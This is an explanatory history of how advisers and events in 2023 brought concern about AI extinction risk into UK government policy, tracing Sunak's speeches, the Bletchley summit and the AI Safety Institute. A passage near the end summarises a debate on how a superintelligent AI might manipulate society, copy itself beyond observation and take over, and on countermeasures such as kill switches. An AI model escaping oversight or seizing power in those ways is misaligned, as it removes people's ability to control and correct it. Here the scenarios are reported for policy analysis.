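# The advisers who brought concern about AI extinction into the UK government in 2023

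## The people, the posts and the events of 2023

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government, which had presented artificial intelligence mainly as a source of economic growth, began to treat it also as a possible danger to humanity. In March ministers published a white paper (a statement of intended policy) that left AI to existing regulators. By November Sunak had hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Several people from outside the civil service were closely involved in this change. Matt Clifford, an investor, advised on the government's AI taskforce and then prepared the summit. Ian Hogarth, another investor, chaired the taskforce. In a June 2023 report, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, urged the government to build a national laboratory for AI safety. It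 is hard to say how much of the change they caused, because influence of this kind is poorly recorded.

Sunak, prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, inherited an AI policy that previous governments had labelled "pro-innovation". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces that policy back through several governments. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing" than superintelligent machines. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government told regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

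In Britain, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both warned of catastrophe from AI in 2014, and in 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, talked to the UN General Assembly about "pink-eyed terminators". Little policy followed. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the later change to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made more people doubt that the light-touch approach was enough. Their explanation doesn't involve advisers, and it is the obvious alternative to explanations that do.

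### The terms and the two open letters

ChatGPT runs on a foundation model: a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and those about to exceed them. The label therefore moves. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was at the frontier in early 2023 and has long since fallen behind it. (Governments had to haggle over the term. Clifford told MPs after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), that the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious when preparations began.)

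Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "AI safety" is a much broader term, which Clifford extended at the same hearing to cover biased decisions and interference in elections, so a minister who talks about safety may or may not have extinction in mind.

Two short public texts brought the extreme risks into the news that spring. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly.

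The other text was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The March letter had made a demand that a government could grant or refuse, but the statement called only for the risk to be made a priority, so a minister could agree with it without having a policy.

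### Clifford, Hogarth and the others

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First in 2011, according to UKTN's *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit* (2023). The firm finds would-be founders, helps them build technology start-ups and connects them with investors. In 2022, before he had any AI brief, the Johnson government made him the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research with little bureaucracy. The UK government's *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency* announced the appointment.

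Clifford held two separate AI posts in 2023. The earlier one concerned the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 24 April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* announced funding for the unit and said that Clifford would advise the prime minister and the technology secretary on its development while ministers looked for a permanent chair. Ministers had first announced the Taskforce in the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), a foreign and defence policy paper that RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March.

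This advisory role has no official start or end date. The UK government's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, lists four appointments at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, and the earliest begins on 1 August 2023. The April announcement is the best available evidence of when the role began. Clifford still held it on 5 June, when *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, a news agency report in The Irish Times, described him as advising Sunak on the Taskforce. The stated reason for the role ended later that month, when the Taskforce's chair was appointed.

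The second post was prime minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit. The register dates it from 1 August to 2 November 2023, and ministers announced it on 10 August in *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*. Clifford shared the job with Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford who had been deputy national security adviser and the UK's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the G7 and G20. They represented Sunak to other governments and to companies, though the appointment was within DSIT. Clifford gave slightly different dates on 8 November, when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, at about the end of August, and that his last day would be 10 November. Perhaps he was counting only full-time work. By either account, he took up the post well after Sunak had announced the summit.

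The register lists him on AISI's advisory board from 3 November 2023. In the summer of 2024 he led a review of AI policy for the new Labour government, and in January 2025 he became the prime minister's AI opportunities adviser, a post he left later that year, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced his appointment on 2 September 2026. Four days later he resigned from ARIA, as the science minister Chris McDonald told the committee in a letter (McDonald (2026)), though he agreed to stay until 6 November. Sunak had already taken a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, which is the subject of the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

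Ian Hogarth co-founded Songkick, a service for finding concerts, and became a partner in the venture capital fund Plural. Since 2018 he had also written the annual *State of AI* report with the investor Nathan Benaich, according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce*. Ministers announced him as chair of the Taskforce on 18 June 2023. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Michelle Donelan was technology secretary in April and again by August, and Chloe Smith covered for her in June.

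The UK government's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists his term as beginning on 12 June 2023 but later gives his appointment date as 14 June. He stayed on when the Taskforce became AISI in November 2023 and when ministers renamed that body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. His listed term runs to 9 December 2025.

Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and former ministerial aide, was Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024. He had a lower public profile than the other advisers. The Oxford Martin School's staff profile, *Henry de Zoete*, credits him with leading the UK's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of AISI. He became the institute's director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

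The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former Labour prime minister, sells advice to governments and publishes its own proposals. Blair issued the June report jointly with William Hague, a former Conservative leader, which gave it a hearing in both main parties. Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth wrote it (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *A New National Purpose*). Writing it gave them no government post and no direct access to Sunak, so any influence it had must have come through its readers or through unpublished conversations.

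### Timeline

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces the Taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 29 March | DSIT publishes the white paper on AI regulation |
| 24 April | The government commits £100 million to the Taskforce and names Clifford as adviser |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
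| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces that the UK will host a summit on AI safety |
| 12 June | Sunak tells London Tech Week that the three companies will give the UK early or priority access to models |
| 12 June | Hogarth's term as chair of the Taskforce begins, by the register |
| 13 June | The Tony Blair Institute publishes its report |
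| 18 June | The government announces Hogarth's appointment |
| 1 August | Clifford's term as summit representative begins, by the register |
| 10 August | The government announces Clifford and Black as summit representatives |
| 7 September | The Taskforce publishes its first progress report, as the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1 November | The summit opens and 28 countries endorse the Bletchley declaration |
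| 2 November | Nine AI companies and a smaller group of governments agree on testing models before release |

### Four tests of influence

The appointments listed here may be a result of the change in policy rather than its cause, because a prime minister who is already worried about AI will tend to appoint people who share the worry. A claim that an adviser caused a policy is more credible the more of these tests it passes: the adviser had access to the decision-maker before the decision, the proposal came before the policy, the two share some detail that was not already in wide circulation, and people who were present confirm the claim.

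Access is the easiest to check, and it already rules some things out. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. Hogarth became chair days later, and Clifford's summit post began nearly eight weeks later, so neither of those posts can have been the channel through which Sunak got the idea. Clifford's earlier role on the Taskforce could have been, since it gave him a line to Sunak from 24 April at the latest. (At the latest, because people talk before anyone appoints them. A register shows when access became official.)

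Publication dates are similarly weak evidence of whether a proposal came before a policy. The Blair institute's report appeared six days after the summit announcement, so the published text did not prompt it, but a draft might have reached No 10, the prime minister's office, earlier. Governments also usually make decisions some time before they announce them. Even being the first to suggest an AI summit to Sunak in the spring of 2023 would be weak grounds for credit, because the idea was already old. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, the Lords committee of 2018 had recommended a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, to take place by the end of 2019.

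Evidence that an adviser influenced a minister needs a distinctive detail that both of them used. Suppose that in June 2023 Clifford had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a meeting, and a minister had made the same comparison in a speech a week later. The shared wording would mostly show that both had read the same news, because the comparison came from the extinction statement and was in The Irish Times by 5 June, in the article that reported Clifford's views. Two weeks later UKTN quoted the statement's opening words in its story on Hogarth. The minister could have got the phrase from Clifford, a civil servant's briefing or the radio. An odd budget figure, or a power for the new body that nobody else had proposed, would be much stronger evidence of Clifford's influence.

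According to his Oxford profile, de Zoete led on the summit and on AISI. The government announced in August that Clifford and Black were in charge of preparing the summit. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared beside Clifford before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, credited Hogarth with gathering a powerful advisory board around the Taskforce. These accounts can all be true, because people carrying out a decision can divide the work, but they don't show who persuaded Sunak to make the decision. Witnesses could supply what the documents lack on that question, and the most useful would be people who were in No 10 in April and May, preferably with no credit of their own to claim.

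## Government documents and speeches: what changed in Sunak's message, and when

The government dated its main texts about AI, so they show fairly exactly when Sunak's message changed. It is harder to tell who changed it, because officials and political advisers draft what ministers sign and don't put their names to the drafts. The texts were also written for different audiences. A white paper for regulators, a speech to start-up founders and a communiqué that China had to accept would differ in tone even if nobody in No 10 had changed their mind.

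### March and April: safety as a reason to trust AI

The UK Government's white paper of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), is mostly about growth. In her foreword Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that Britain should become an "AI superpower". She listed risks including physical harm, damage to mental health and threats to national security, but she argued for dealing with them mainly because people who distrust AI won't use it, and Britain would then miss many of the benefits. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, starting with "safety, security and robustness". The government planned no new regulator and, to begin with, no new law.

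Ministers were just as cautious about foundation models, judging it "premature to take specific regulatory action" because action might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. They also warned against giving the companies that build these models too much responsibility merely because other businesses might use the models in many ways. Their one tougher suggestion was that the government might track how much computing power developers used to train their models, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

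Existential risk comes up in a box about a proposed central team to assess AI risks across the whole economy. The team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as biosecurity and "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work.) In the next paragraph, ministers added that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating some risk.

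This seems to be the first mention of existential risk from AI in a policy paper from Sunak's government, but the concern was older. Boris Johnson's government included a section on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development" in its *National AI Strategy* of 2021, and wrote there that it took seriously the long-term risk from a non-aligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human intentions. A year later the government told regulators to leave hypothetical concerns aside, so the box of March 2023 was a small step back towards the position of 2021.

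That box is evidence against the claim that the advisers of 2023 brought the idea of extinction into government. Ministers published it almost four weeks before they named Clifford as an adviser. The pause letter had come out only a week before the box, probably too late to shape a long official paper. Some official had already thought the risk worth writing down. The advisers may have helped get it into the prime minister's speeches.

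Concern about extinction was not yet part of the message on 24 April, when the UK government announced £100 million for the Taskforce. Officials made an economic case for the money, citing research suggesting that broad adoption of foundation models could triple national productivity growth, and a prediction that the technology would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade. The Taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure and AI for public services, and to start its first pilots within six months. It was also to build "sovereign" capabilities, so that the country would depend less on foreign companies for its AI.

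Yet the same press release refers to Britain "acting as a global standard bearer for AI safety", and is the earliest government text to present safety as something the country would be known for. Ministers had come close in the white paper, where they saw a leading role for Britain in AI assurance, the auditing and checking of AI systems. Donelan also said that the Taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of models because, as she had argued in March, the public and business needed to trust AI before they would adopt it. "Safety" here seems to have meant products that work as they should. The announcement that gave Clifford his advisory role does not mention a danger to humanity.

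### May and June: extreme risks reach Sunak's own statements

Journalists noticed a change in Sunak's message in mid-May, when he said around the G7 summit in Japan that AI needed "guardrails" and that regulation would have to evolve with the technology. Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) treated the remarks as a sign that some leaders were growing more nervous. The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* (2023) called them "a hardening in tone". But the dangers in The National's report were lost jobs and disinformation, and Sunak had not yet spoken publicly about extinction.

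Existential risk entered a statement in Sunak's name on 24 May, six days after those remarks. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It doesn't elaborate on those threats, quote Sunak about them or indicate who raised them. The executives are obvious candidates, since Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement the following week, but only insiders' accounts could settle that.

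Otherwise the joint statement stays close to the March policy. Sunak called AI "the defining technology of our time", said that guardrails would give the public confidence in it, and defended the white paper as an "agile response". The one new element was that the Taskforce would also develop approaches to AI safety that could inform international ones. It was still supposed to improve public services, and the companies agreed to help it do so.

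On 7 June ministers used the fear of extinction to justify holding a global summit on AI. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the warning that "dozens of leading experts" had given the week before in the extinction statement. The summit was to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. Sunak himself was milder in the release, saying that AI had to be "safe and secure". Much of the rest promoted the UK's AI industry. Officials mentioned the sector's £3.7 billion contribution to the economy, its 50,000 jobs, the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the decision of Palantir, an American data company, to put its European AI headquarters in Britain. They also argued that leaving the EU let the country act faster.

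This announcement came only eight days after the extinction statement. That is little time to conceive an international summit, so No 10 may already have had the plan and used the experts' warning to justify it.

Five days later, Sunak spoke to founders and investors. *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) began with growth, one of his five priorities for government, and with the 134 "unicorns" (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) that the country had created in a decade. He spent two sentences on the dangers. He said he knew that people were concerned and that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of threats to values and freedoms "through to the most extreme risks of all", which he didn't specify.

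He then set out a three-part strategy of safety research at home, the summit, and the use of AI in public services. "Leading on AI also means leading on AI safety," he told the audience, and he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. This was a much bolder version of the April line about a standard bearer. His press office still put the opportunities first in the UK Government headline, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*.

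Sunak had announced no rules, but the word "regulation" led some people to expect more regulation. In a briefing the following week, *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), the law firm Stephenson Harwood read the speech as part of a move away from an innovation-first approach and towards greater regulation, though it noted that Sunak wanted the rules to stay balanced. In October, Sunak rejected early rules as "a point of principle".

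Because these texts had such different audiences, the best evidence of a change is what the government wrote at different times about one and the same thing. The £100 million for the Taskforce allows that comparison. In April it was money for infrastructure and public services. On 12 June Sunak used the same sum to argue that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". On 18 June the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment and made safety research a "key focus" of the Taskforce for the months before the summit. Hogarth, in the same release, described AI safety as a field that had been under-resourced. No new money had arrived. (The older description survived in places. A ministerial statement on the website of UK Parliament, which also covers the Taskforce's change of name in September, still has the £100 million helping the country to adopt "the next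 generation of safe AI".)

The stated purpose of the money changed between 24 April and 12 June. Clifford was advising on the Taskforce for most or all of that time, so the timing is more consistent with his influence than with that of Hogarth or the Tony Blair Institute's report, which both arrived at the end of the period. But in those weeks Sunak also went to the G7 summit and met the three company heads, and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. When Sunak and his officials gave a source for their concern in June, they cited the experts and the "pioneers". Ministers rarely credit an adviser in a speech, so Clifford's absence from these texts is only weak evidence against his influence.

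### October and November: the state as tester

Sunak added the word "extinction" to his message on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), which he gave at the Royal Society. He said it would have been easy to talk about AI's opportunities, but that the responsible thing was to address fears about it. He listed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then described the "most unlikely but extreme" case, in which humanity completely lost control of a superintelligent AI, and read out the extinction statement. But he also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

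Sunak argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious if the unlikely happened, and because leaders could hardly ignore a danger that the developers themselves were warning about. His reasoning was close to that in the March box, which also described existential risk as improbable and severe. Ministers had concluded in March that a team of officials should monitor the risk, but by October the prime minister thought it deserved a public speech, a summit and a new institute.

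Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech. He argued for it mainly on grounds that even someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could accept, rather than on the risk of extinction. He said that only the companies were testing their models for safety, that they did not always understand what the models might become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best ones fastest. He said they should not be "marking their own homework", especially since only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

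In the speech, Sunak also favoured testing over immediate legislation. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The institute would develop that understanding first. An expert whose reaction the Science Media Centre published objected that Sunak seemed content to let companies keep marking their own homework. The criticism has some force, because Sunak relied on access that companies had granted voluntarily, and nothing in the speech would have obliged them to hand over a model.

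The following week at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It opens with the benefits of AI, covers bias and privacy, and says countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, terms also used in the British white paper. The declaration is weak evidence of what Sunak believed, because its wording had to suit the US, China and 26 other parties besides the UK, but it is better evidence of how much of the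 British position other governments would accept.

A smaller group went further on 2 November. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies, this time without China. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that these governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. Yoshua Bengio would chair an international report on the science of AI, which Sunak had modelled on the UN's climate panel, and South Korea and France would host further summits. Sunak again listed loss of control last, as the most extreme risk.

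Sunak also softened slightly on legislation. According to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he said at the summit that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary eventually, but for now it was better to move quickly without them.

### February 2024: a case for binding rules, later

The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its formal reply to comments on the white paper, came out on 6 February. In it, ministers sorted the risks of AI into societal harms, misuse and "autonomy risks", meaning the danger that AI systems might reduce human control and increase their own influence. They devoted 22 numbered paragraphs to societal harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, nine to misuse and two to autonomy. They said they did not mean to rank the risks, and they relied on AISI's testing to address autonomy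 as well. Still, little in the document suggests that the prime minister had quoted a warning of extinction three months earlier.

Its most important passage concerns the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In March 2023 ministers had wanted to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology, and had worried about burdening the companies that build foundation models. They now accepted that this approach might miss significant risks, because a flaw in one general-purpose model could cause harm in many sectors at once and no single regulator covered it. New duties for the developers, they suggested, might work better. They proposed selecting the models to include by combining the computing power used in training, an idea from the white paper, with tests of capability.

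Ministers repeated Sunak's phrase about not rushing to regulate. They expected "legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", but set no date for it. Before passing a law, they would need to conclude that voluntary measures were not enough, that existing powers could not deal with the risks, and that new rules would not unduly dampen innovation. Sunak left office five months later without bringing in such a law.

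### Did Sunak turn from growth to risk?

Sunak talked more about risk without talking less about growth, so he had not turned from one to the other. Even the Royal Society speech, the gloomiest of the series, ends with a long section on productivity, start-ups and cures for disease. In it he announced another £100 million for using AI to find treatments, as much as the Taskforce had received, and cited almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers.

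Sunak also presented AI safety as a source of economic growth. In March and April the argument had been that people would trust safe AI and therefore use it. In June he described the whole safety strategy as part of making Britain "the best country in the world for tech". By the autumn he had added a second argument, that safety would attract business from abroad. "The future of AI is safe AI," he said, and a country that led in it would attract more of the new jobs and investment. Ministers included that passage in the executive summary of the February response.

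A prime minister interested only in growth could therefore have given most of these speeches, but he would have had less reason to give all of the October one. Telling voters about superintelligence had little commercial advantage, and neither did publishing the intelligence agencies' assessment of what AI might do in the wrong hands. Inviting China to the summit had a political downside, as Sunak acknowledged. These choices suggest that he took the extreme risks seriously to some degree, though a wish to be seen as a statesman would also explain them.

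Sunak's speech drew nearly opposite criticisms, each based on something he had said. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that some experts thought he was still putting speculative catastrophes ahead of harms that AI was already causing. The critic at the Science Media Centre worried that he was promoting the wide adoption of tools whose safety nobody had established.

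Sunak kept the growth policy and the reluctance to legislate, and added a safety policy that he hoped would also serve growth, so "a turn from growth to risk" describes his message poorly. The addition was substantial. According to the February 2024 response, DSIT had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023. By the end of that year, the AI policy directorate and AISI together had more than 160, and ministers planned to have over 270 in 2024.

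## The advisers' own statements: how far each believed in an extinction risk

Hogarth, Clifford and James Phillips all warned about AI in public in 2023, but their concerns differed. Hogarth wrote that AI might destroy the human race. Phillips, one of the Tony Blair Institute report's four authors, also took that danger seriously, but thought people could do more about it than the most pessimistic experts believed. Clifford talked mainly about weapons and hacking, and when an interviewer asked him for the chance of extinction, he said only that it was "not zero". The claim that advisers brought concern about extinction into government therefore fits Clifford least well, although he was the only one of the three with an official channel to Sunak in April and May, when the government's message was changing.

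### Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI"

Hogarth set out his view in an essay for the Financial Times in April 2023, two months before he became chair of the Taskforce. The reading site Longreads recommended the essay in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), and the news site Futurism quoted much of it in Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*.

Hogarth began by recounting a conversation with a machine-learning researcher, who had told him that artificial general intelligence could arrive at any time "from now onwards". Hogarth added that many experts disagreed, and that estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. He asked why the researcher wasn't warning people if he thought something so dangerous might be close. Hogarth wrote that the researcher seemed to feel the responsibility, but also to be "pulled along by the rapidity of progress".

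Hogarth thought the abbreviation AGI didn't convey how big a change the technology would be, so he wrote "God-like AI" instead. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He said that nobody had built one and that it was very hard to predict when anyone would. But he thought such a machine could be "a force beyond our control or understanding", and that it might make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

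He then said that a few companies were racing to build this machine, that the race had sped up, and that they did not yet know how to do it safely and had no oversight. He urged them to spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The race helps to explain why they had not already done so, since a company that diverts staff and computing power to safety risks falling behind one that doesn't.

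Hogarth saw "two paths to disaster". On one, AI harms particular groups of people, which he said was already happening. The other could quickly affect all life on Earth, which he illustrated with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In it, the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The UN knows that badly specified goals are dangerous, so it requires the by-products to be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AGI designs a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

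Russell's story illustrates well how a careful instruction can leave out something vital. It is less convincing as a forecast, because Russell assumes that the UN would release an untested catalyst into the sea. Somebody has to give the machine that power or fail to stop it from taking it, and people who accept that instructions can be flawed in this way often disagree about whether that would happen.

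Hogarth also had an objection that doesn't depend on extinction at all. He had thought about the world his four-year-old son would grow up in, and had become angry that decisions affecting every life on Earth might fall to "a small group of private companies without democratic oversight". A reader who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could still agree with that. (Hogarth admitted that he belonged to this world himself, having invested in more than 50 AI start-ups.)

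He wanted the companies to cooperate instead of competing, concentrate on safety and accept some government oversight. He had also signed the pause letter of March 2023, which called for a halt in training the largest models. But he had made little headway with other investors, according to Al-Sibai, and he thought the race would go on until "a major misuse event" woke up the public and governments.

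That prediction was too gloomy, at least about the British government. There was no catastrophe, yet by late June ministers had put Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce. They could have read the essay before they chose him, so his appointment was probably a result of their worry rather than its cause. The essay might still have influenced them, as any journalism they read that spring might have.

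### Clifford on TalkTV

On 5 June 2023, two days before the government announced the summit, Clifford appeared on TalkTV. The journalist Tom Newton Dunn interviewed him, according to Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor* (2023). A Press Association story spread Clifford's answers around the world, and LBC's *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two years* (2023) is one of the fuller versions.

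Clifford separated near-term from long-term risks. He called the near-term ones "actually pretty scary" because people could already use AI to find new recipes for biological weapons or to launch large cyber-attacks. The most quoted words of the interview describe threats short of extinction. He said the models he expected to exist in two years' time could pose very dangerous threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans".

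He attributed concern about the long-term risk to other people, and his remarks do not show that he shared it. He said this was the kind of existential risk that "the letter writers" had in mind, meaning the signatories of the extinction statement, and that it was about what happens "once we effectively create a new species". He did not call their fear foolish. The National reported that he compared it with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people found it easy to dismiss warnings about something unfamiliar.

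There were several versions of "two years" in the coverage, and they are easy to mix up:

- Models might help people to kill many others with biological or cyber weapons. This was Clifford's own expectation of what could be possible in two years.
- Computers might surpass human intelligence. Clifford said that two years for this was at the "bullish end of the spectrum", so he regarded it as one of the faster forecasts. Mugglehead's headline presented it as his prediction.
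- Governments might find themselves facing very powerful systems if they did not start thinking about regulation and safety at once. Verdict inflated this into a warning that society might have two years "to save the world".

Newspapers also disagreed about Clifford's most important answer, which came when Newton Dunn asked what percentage chance he would give that AI could wipe out humanity. The Press Association quoted him as replying, "I think it is not zero." Verdict reported that he believed there was a "zero" percentage chance. The Press Association's version is much more likely to be right, because it quotes a whole sentence, whereas Verdict quotes a single word within a paraphrase, and "not" is easily dropped by mistake. The Independent's *AI could 'kill many humans' within two years, warns Sunak adviser* also has "not zero", but it shares so much wording with the agency's story that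 it adds little independent confirmation.

"Not zero" is a weak statement, because someone could say it whether they thought extinction almost inconceivable or likely. The adviser may have said it because he took the possibility seriously, or because he didn't want to give a number on live television.

Clifford soon distanced himself from the coverage. According to Verdict, he wrote on Twitter that the short-term and long-term risks were real and deserved urgent thought, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". The IET, the professional body for engineers, reported a stronger statement from him that the headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views. The two statements are compatible, because he had said that models might by then be capable of helping to cause mass deaths, while a hurried reader of the headlines would have thought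 he expected the deaths.

Clifford told TalkTV that the focus should be on learning how to control AI models, "because right now we don't". He wanted global regulation, and thought countries such as Russia and China should hear the same message. This was close to what No 10 was already telling journalists. Sunak was about to fly to Washington, and The National and The Independent reported that he would suggest an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Clifford might have given Sunak that idea, or might have been repeating the government's line.

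No 10 did not disown him. Sunak's spokesman said that the government was "not complacent" about the risks, and that AI also offered significant opportunities. Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy, was less sympathetic. The day after the interview, he told an industry conference that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing. A day later the government cited the extinction statement as a reason for its summit. Ministers evidently had not agreed that week on how alarming their message should be, and the adviser's widely reported interview may have made the subject harder to avoid.

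### Phillips after No 10

James Phillips studied motor control as a neuroscientist before he became a special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology. He was one of the "weirdos and misfits" whom Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, brought into No 10. In *Mind games*, an October essay for The Spectator, Phillips (2023) recalled that his No 10 team had often talked to AI researchers, some of whom believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. He wrote that some were frightened of what they were building because their systems did things they could neither understand nor predict.

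If he remembered this accurately, people in No 10 were worrying about superintelligence before Sunak's advisers were appointed. He was writing a few days before the Bletchley summit, when having seen the danger early would have reflected well on him. But his recollection is plausible, because Johnson's government included a line about the long-term risk of AGI in its 2021 AI strategy.

Few officials seem to have come to share Phillips's worry through him. In Phillips and Yudkowsky (2023), *Should we fear AI?*, a conversation The Spectator published in July, he said that senior government science advisers did not seem to understand what companies like OpenAI were ultimately trying to build. By then Sunak had been promoting the summit for more than a month.

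Eliezer Yudkowsky, head of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is among the best-known pessimists about AI. He told Phillips that if companies built a superintelligence with anything like current methods, the chance that everyone would die was "like 99 per cent". Phillips agreed that some form of superintelligence could end the world, but gave no figure. He said "the critical point" was that nobody knew how to align such a machine with human values. For most of the conversation, they argued about whether a very intelligent machine could take over.

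Phillips argued that intelligence is only one source of power. Generals' power depends on who trusts them and who controls physical access, and a brilliant machine might still lack that access. He also thought that a machine would have to learn to manipulate a civilisation by trial and error, because nobody can simulate a whole society perfectly, and that people could catch its early attempts. Engineers could limit how much data it sent out and hide the location of its kill switch.

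Yudkowsky replied that nobody gave humans sharp claws or thick hides, but they worked out how to forge iron, and a machine cleverer than humanity would likewise find its own routes to power. He added that once a system had copied itself onto another computer, nobody would be observing it. Phillips hoped that researchers would learn a lot about safety before they built anything truly dangerous. Yudkowsky thought this was too much to hope for, because aircraft designers crash prototypes before one flies properly, and a failed prototype of this kind could kill everyone.

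Yudkowsky and Phillips disagreed about policy for a more practical reason. Yudkowsky wanted to "shut it all down". Phillips didn't think politics could achieve that, because China and the United States would each need to be very sure that the other had no secret laboratory. After Covid, he doubted that anyone could verify much in China. He preferred an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, where both sides could see the work. He also favoured public investment in AI systems whose workings people can interpret, and thought there was "a strong chance that AI is a huge benefit".

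He was more impatient in October. He wrote of "when (rather than 'if')" superintelligence arrived, and complained that the companies tested their models only after building them, and with partners they had chosen themselves. He called for a proper audit before release, an independent body to judge the risks, and physical security around advanced models. He suggested that the government could also promote a cap on the computing power used in training. Some of his examples, such as an AI system that had come up with 40,000 possible toxins in a few hours, were closer to Clifford's.

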